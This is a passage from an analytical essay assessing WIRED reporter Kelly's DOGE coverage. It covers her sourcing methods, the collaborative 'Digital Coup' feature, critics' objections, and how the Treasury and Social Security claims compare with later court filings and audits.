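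Borges alleged that the data was exposed to theft, not that anyone had stolen it. The lawyers cited several of Kelly's WIRED stories for the backgrounds of DOGE staff, so those passages aren't independent support for her reporting. The account of the cloud copy relies on internal emails and forms. It describes officials overriding the agency's security advice, which is relevant to her question about checks. It isn't evidence about the IRS work or Foundry, because the copy was in an Amazon cloud account at a single agency.

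The agency at first denied Borges's allegations. On 16 January 2026, the government corrected its evidence in the lawsuit, and a lawyer for the unions sent the correction to the appeals court (Swift, 2026). In the correction, Justice Department lawyers acknowledged that a DOGE staff member had emailed DHS a locked file on 3 March 2025, copying in a senior DOGE adviser, Steve Davis, and a DOGE associate at the Labor Department. The agency couldn't open the file but believed it held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. For ten days that month, DOGE staff had also shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service that the agency hadn't approved. The agency couldn't tell what they had shared or whether it was still on Cloudflare.

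The emailed file comes closest to what Kelly and Elliott described, because it apparently moved addresses from Social Security to DHS, the department responsible for deportations. But it was sent as an email attachment, and Social Security had approved some release of data to DHS, so the troubling part may be who was copied in. The lawyers didn't mention Palantir or a shared database, or address Borges's cloud copy. They did, however, partly support another of his claims by admitting that a DOGE staff member was searching Numident on the morning of 24 March, four days after the judge's order.

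The agency had told the court in March 2025 that it monitored its network continuously, but according to the correction, it learned about the Cloudflare links only from a review of records it obtained in October or later.

In March 2026 the Social Security Administration's inspector general was reviewing a complaint about a former DOGE employee's possible misuse of data. *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (Fowler, Joffe-Block and Bond, 2026) reports that a whistleblower had separately alleged that a former DOGE engineer claimed to have kept copies of two databases, at least one on a thumb drive. The agency said the allegation was false, and The Washington Post, which broke the story, couldn't verify it.

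Blumenthal and Warren (2026) wrote in a Senate letter that in June a former career official described how DOGE had pushed the Social Security Administration to mark more than 6,000 immigrants as dead in its records. If that account is accurate, DOGE was using Social Security records against immigrants without needing a new database. *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration* was still going later that month, when Hollander (2026) refused a government request to withdraw or pause one of her orders.

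### The voter rolls

Kelly's IRS sources told her that DOGE staff had downloaded voting data from states including Pennsylvania and Florida. A March 2025 email gives some support to the Florida claim. In it, Moghaddassi asked an aide to the state's governor for voter registration and voting data "to check for voter fraud", Michigan Public reported. The email doesn't establish that he got the data.

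Antonio Gracias, an investor and friend of Musk who worked with DOGE at Social Security, said his team had compared the agency's records with voter rolls and found noncitizens who had voted. In June, Kelly told Democracy Now!, "I doubt they found much", but acknowledged that there was little information about the results. Figures already public supported her doubt. Gracias had spoken of "thousands" of noncitizens in a handful of states, but at the end of April he said DOGE had referred 57 cases for prosecution, involving people who "may or may not have voted". Public voter lists also usually lack Social Security numbers, which makes false matches more likely.

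The January 2026 correction also revealed that a political advocacy group seeking to overturn election results in some states had asked two DOGE staff members to analyze voter rolls, and that one of them signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with the group. The agency referred both for possible violations of the law against using a government job for politics, but had found no evidence that Social Security data reached the group. The correction shows that DOGE's interest in voter rolls went further than the public knew when Kelly spoke, but it gives no results from the matching, so it doesn't show whether her doubt was justified.

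## How did she get these stories, and how far can they be checked?

Kelly's DOGE stories depended on federal employees who could lose their jobs for talking to her. She told Nieman Storyboard that many felt called to talk anyway because of their oath of office.

### Agreeing terms

Kelly starts from the assumption that "these people have no reason to trust me", and she treats each source as a continuing relationship instead of a single interview. She explains at the outset that "on background" means she can use what a person says but not the person's name. Her example of how she would identify someone in print is "a source at the CFPB", the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An employee who has never dealt with the press would not otherwise know what the phrase means in practice.

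Readers learn from the label where the source works, but not whether the source runs the system in question or heard about it from a colleague. A more specific label, such as "a database administrator at the CFPB", would give readers more information but might also let the source's manager identify them.

Kelly uses Signal, an app that encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, but she thinks journalists rely on it too much. "You will not be safe by default," she said, because anyone in the conversation can take a screenshot and post it. She advises writing every message with that in mind. Shortly before the interview, senior Trump officials had mistakenly added Jeffrey Goldberg of The Atlantic to a Signal chat about an impending attack in Yemen, which let him read the messages despite the encryption.

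It also can't stop the government from seizing a phone. Hannah Natanson of The Washington Post, who covered the same upheaval, posted her Signal contact on a Reddit forum for federal workers and had more than 100 message requests by the next morning. On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched her home and took her devices in an investigation of a contractor accused of leaking classified material. A judge barred the Justice Department from searching the devices directly, and the government appealed. In Nieman Reports' *A Tip Line, a Crackdown, and a Chilling Effect* (2026), Natanson said her tips had "completely dried up". The search came almost a year after Kelly described her sources' fears, and it makes those fears look reasonable.

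Natanson also said she verified strangers' identities by asking for a photo of their government ID, which Signal can delete after one viewing, or by having them hold up the ID on a video call. This confirms that a source works at an agency, but not that the source is right about what is happening there.

### Making "Digital Coup"

For the "Digital Coup" feature, WIRED's reporters typed notes left over from their daily stories, including conversations and colorful details, into one shared Google Doc. About three editors worked in what Kelly called "essentially shifts" to arrange the notes into a narrative. The writers then came back to add material and write it out properly. Kelly, who had never worked on a story with so many bylines, described the process as "organized chaos".

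For its feature on DOGE's first six weeks, WIRED spoke to more than 150 federal workers, policy experts and Musk enthusiasts, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Inside Elon Musk’s ‘Digital Coup’* (2025), which lists the feature as a finalist. People close to Musk described how he talked about DOGE in private settings, such as the invitation-only banquet of Washington's Alfalfa Club.

This way of working makes it almost impossible to credit any one finding in the feature to Kelly. A detail could have come from her source, gone into the document, and reached print in a paragraph that an editor placed and a colleague rewrote. *No Fanboys Need Apply* (Greenwell, 2026) lists all nine bylines, which include two of the editors, Leah Feiger and Tim Marchman. Kelly's name comes first, but the order doesn't show who found what.

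The same problem affects much of WIRED's other DOGE coverage. Katie Drummond, the magazine's global editorial director, said in The New Yorker Radio Hour's *How Big Tech Sets the Agenda in Trump's America* that many of the stories had several bylines because business and politics reporters worked on them together. Kelly appeared with two of those colleagues, Vittoria Elliott and Zoë Schiffer, on KQED's *Trump's First 100 Days*. WIRED was not unusual in this, since Natanson shared bylines with more than 130 journalists at the Post. It is safer to credit the findings to WIRED, and Kelly personally with what she has said in interviews, such as her June 2025 explanation of how agencies could link their databases.

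### Why a technology magazine?

WIRED had no politics team when Drummond took over in 2023. She hired three reporters and two editors to start one, according to an AP story in Newsday, betting that the overlap between business and politics would become vital for WIRED to cover. She also wanted to lead the coverage of technology spreading disinformation in the 2024 campaign, but that story turned out to be smaller than expected. One reporter was already covering Musk as a beat, and when Musk endorsed Trump that summer, Drummond began moving people over from the business desk and other teams. *Wired’s Drummond explains its DOGE strategy* (Roush, 2025) quotes her statement that the reporters had been "sourcing up" in and around federal agencies before the inauguration.

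In *Staring Into the DOGE Abyss With WIRED's Tim Marchman*, an early 2025 interview excerpted by Lambert, Marchman gave two reasons for the success of the politics, science and security coverage he directs at WIRED. He said the magazine had clearly told sources how to contact it securely and had a long record of protecting them. Its reporters also knew "how to think about systems", so they could often grasp why a tip mattered even when they didn't know the software involved.

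A story he described about the Department of Housing and Urban Development illustrates the second point. Two DOGE recruits from the private sector had access to five of the department's systems between them. One of the five controls who may use the others, so a person who can change it could, in theory, let other people into the rest, even though it may sound like the dullest of the five to someone who doesn't work with computers.

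Marchman wouldn't discuss reporting tactics, and his interviewer disclosed that they were close friends, so his account is friendly and incomplete. Elliott was more specific in On the Media's *How Wired Magazine is Scooping the Competition. Plus, Whither the Democrats?* She said she had covered Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 and talked to employees he fired. When federal workers received an email titled "Fork in the Road", she knew that Musk had sent Twitter's staff an email with the same title. Schiffer had written a book about the Twitter takeover.

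Being early also helped. Drummond described a first-mover advantage and a "flood of tips" from inside the agencies. The Twitter experience had a possible drawback, because reporters who expect a repeat may notice similarities sooner than differences.

### Critics and replies

In February 2025 the conservative activist Charlie Kirk accused WIRED of "doxxing DOGE employees", meaning publishing personal information that others could use to harass them. WIRED had named several engineers aged about 19 to 25. Jennifer Grygiel, who teaches communications at Syracuse University, told AP that this wasn't doxxing because the engineers now worked for the government. Elliott said it was wrong for anyone to use the names to find the engineers' families, and that WIRED might have decided differently if the engineers had held little power. Although the people named are still at risk, her distinction is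 sound because the public has an interest in knowing who can open a government database, but not where that person's parents live.

A year later Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril, called WIRED's output "speciously-sourced gossip columns" and suggested buying the magazine. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, agreed in *Trae Stephens Wants to Buy Wired. He’s Right*. He objected to a WIRED job advertisement that listed "tech oligarchs" among the country's power centers, and pointed out that WIRED had published AI-generated articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a fake freelancer. The Blanchard case was a failure of checking, but Tan doesn't identify an error in the DOGE stories. Both men also work in an industry that WIRED covers critically, and Kelly had accused Anduril of looking for opportunity in DOGE's chaos.

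Drummond told The New York Times that anyone who still didn't understand why WIRED covers politics was "either willfully ignorant or a complete idiot" (quoted in Roush, 2026, *How Drummond has remade Wired*). Dave Karpf, who has written at length about the magazine's history, argued that technology executives dislike WIRED because it breaks news and holds them to account. Neither reply addresses the complaint about sourcing. Drummond had given Darcy a better answer in *WIRED for the Moment* (2025), saying that a high-risk story often goes through three or four editors before it reaches her, and that WIRED has its own fact-checkers and lawyers available seven days a week.

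"I am not an activist," Kelly said in Masters of Scale's *Musk and DOGE*, but she added that she and the newsroom had a point of view and that it would be ridiculous to pretend otherwise. By August 2025 she was describing WIRED's subject as the country's "authoritarian turn". Fact-checkers can confirm every sentence of a story, but that doesn't show whether the newsroom would have pursued a tip that made DOGE look good.

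WIRED's point of view is clearest when it writes about motives. In its awards summary, it presents as a finding that DOGE set out to collect data to enforce Trump's agenda, not to modernize government technology. Interviews with staff can establish what DOGE took, but they are much weaker evidence of why, especially as the two aims could coexist. Drummond was more careful in GZERO Media's *Inside Elon Musk and DOGE's "revolutionary" push to reshape Washington* (2025). When asked for an action by DOGE that reflected Musk's far-right politics, she said she couldn't think of one.

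WIRED also profited from the coverage. It gained 62,500 US subscribers in the first two weeks of February 2025 and, by the Times's count, more than 200,000 in the year to March 2026. This growth gave WIRED an incentive to keep publishing critical stories about DOGE, although a serious error would have put those subscriptions at risk.

### The Treasury case

Official investigators have checked one of WIRED's DOGE stories against computer records, but Kelly didn't write it. In early February 2025, four of her colleagues, including Elliott, reported that Marko Elez, a 25-year-old DOGE engineer, had direct access to the Treasury system that makes most federal payments. Their sources said he could change the system's code as well as read it. Treasury and a White House spokeswoman both said his access was "read-only".

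On 11 February a Treasury official, Joseph Gioeli, corrected this in a sworn statement for a lawsuit brought by Democratic attorneys general. He said the department had "mistakenly" given Elez permission to edit a payment database (Stein, 2025, *Treasury revoked editing access ‘mistakenly’ given to DOGE staffer*). As far as Treasury knew, he added, Elez never learned that he had this permission (Nolan, 2025, *A 25-year-old staffer with Elon Musk’s DOGE was accidentally given permission*).

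Two audits followed in 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, compared the access that Treasury had approved with the accounts it set up, and read the logs of what those accounts did. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) preliminarily found that one DOGE employee had briefly been able to create, modify and delete data in one of three payment systems. It found no evidence that he had changed anything. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) attributed the access to human error, which staff caught and fixed the next day.

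WIRED's sources were therefore right that Elez had more than read-only access, and the government's denial was false. But the auditors say the extra access was to data, not code, that it lasted about a day, and that nobody used it. Before Gioeli's statement came out, Senator Ron Wyden wrote that if WIRED was accurate, Treasury had "deliberately misled or outright lied to Congress". It's also possible that the officials who issued the denial didn't know about the mistake. An employee who sees a permission on a screen can report that it exists, but usually can't tell whether somebody intended it.

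GAO also found that a DOGE employee had sent unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team without approval. GAO could establish this because it had system logs and Treasury's forensic analysis of a laptop, records that few of the employee's coworkers would ever see.

### What an insider can know

WIRED later interviewed more than 200 federal workers for an oral history of DOGE. Longreads' *The Story of DOGE, as Told by Federal Workers* (2025) quotes one who logged on to find emails marked "External", "because DOGE just brought in their own servers". The worker saw the marking but, unless they helped run the network, probably heard the explanation about servers from somebody else. A careful reporter has to ask how the source knows each thing. Adding more sources doesn't always help, because twenty people in one building may have heard the same rumor.

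The people who talk are also unrepresentative of the staff. Someone who risks a career to contact a reporter is likely to be alarmed or angry. A GSA employee who found GSAi mildly useful had little reason to call WIRED. DOGE could have supplied the other side, but Drummond said WIRED always asked DOGE staff for comment and "we don't hear back". That was DOGE's choice, but it left readers without DOGE's reasons.

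A source who opposes a project can still be right about it. DOGE told the public little, and some of its engineers wouldn't give their names even to the employees whose jobs they were reviewing, according to Marchman, so the people most likely to reveal a plan were those who disliked it. What they provided could sometimes be checked without trusting them. The recording of Thomas Shedd's staff meeting, for example, is equally good evidence whether or not the person who leaked it admired him.

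Even a recording proves only what Shedd said he wanted, not what GSA went on to build. A memo proves only what managers told staff to do, and a contract proves only what an agency agreed to buy. Official statements vary in reliability. Treasury risked nothing by issuing its first denial, whereas Gioeli could have faced prosecution for lying under oath, and the auditors later supported his version.

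Logs are even better evidence, but only people with legal authority can demand them, and their reviews are slow. GAO began its audit in March 2025 and published it in April 2026. During the first week of the Elez story, readers who rejected anonymous sources would have had to rely on Treasury's account.
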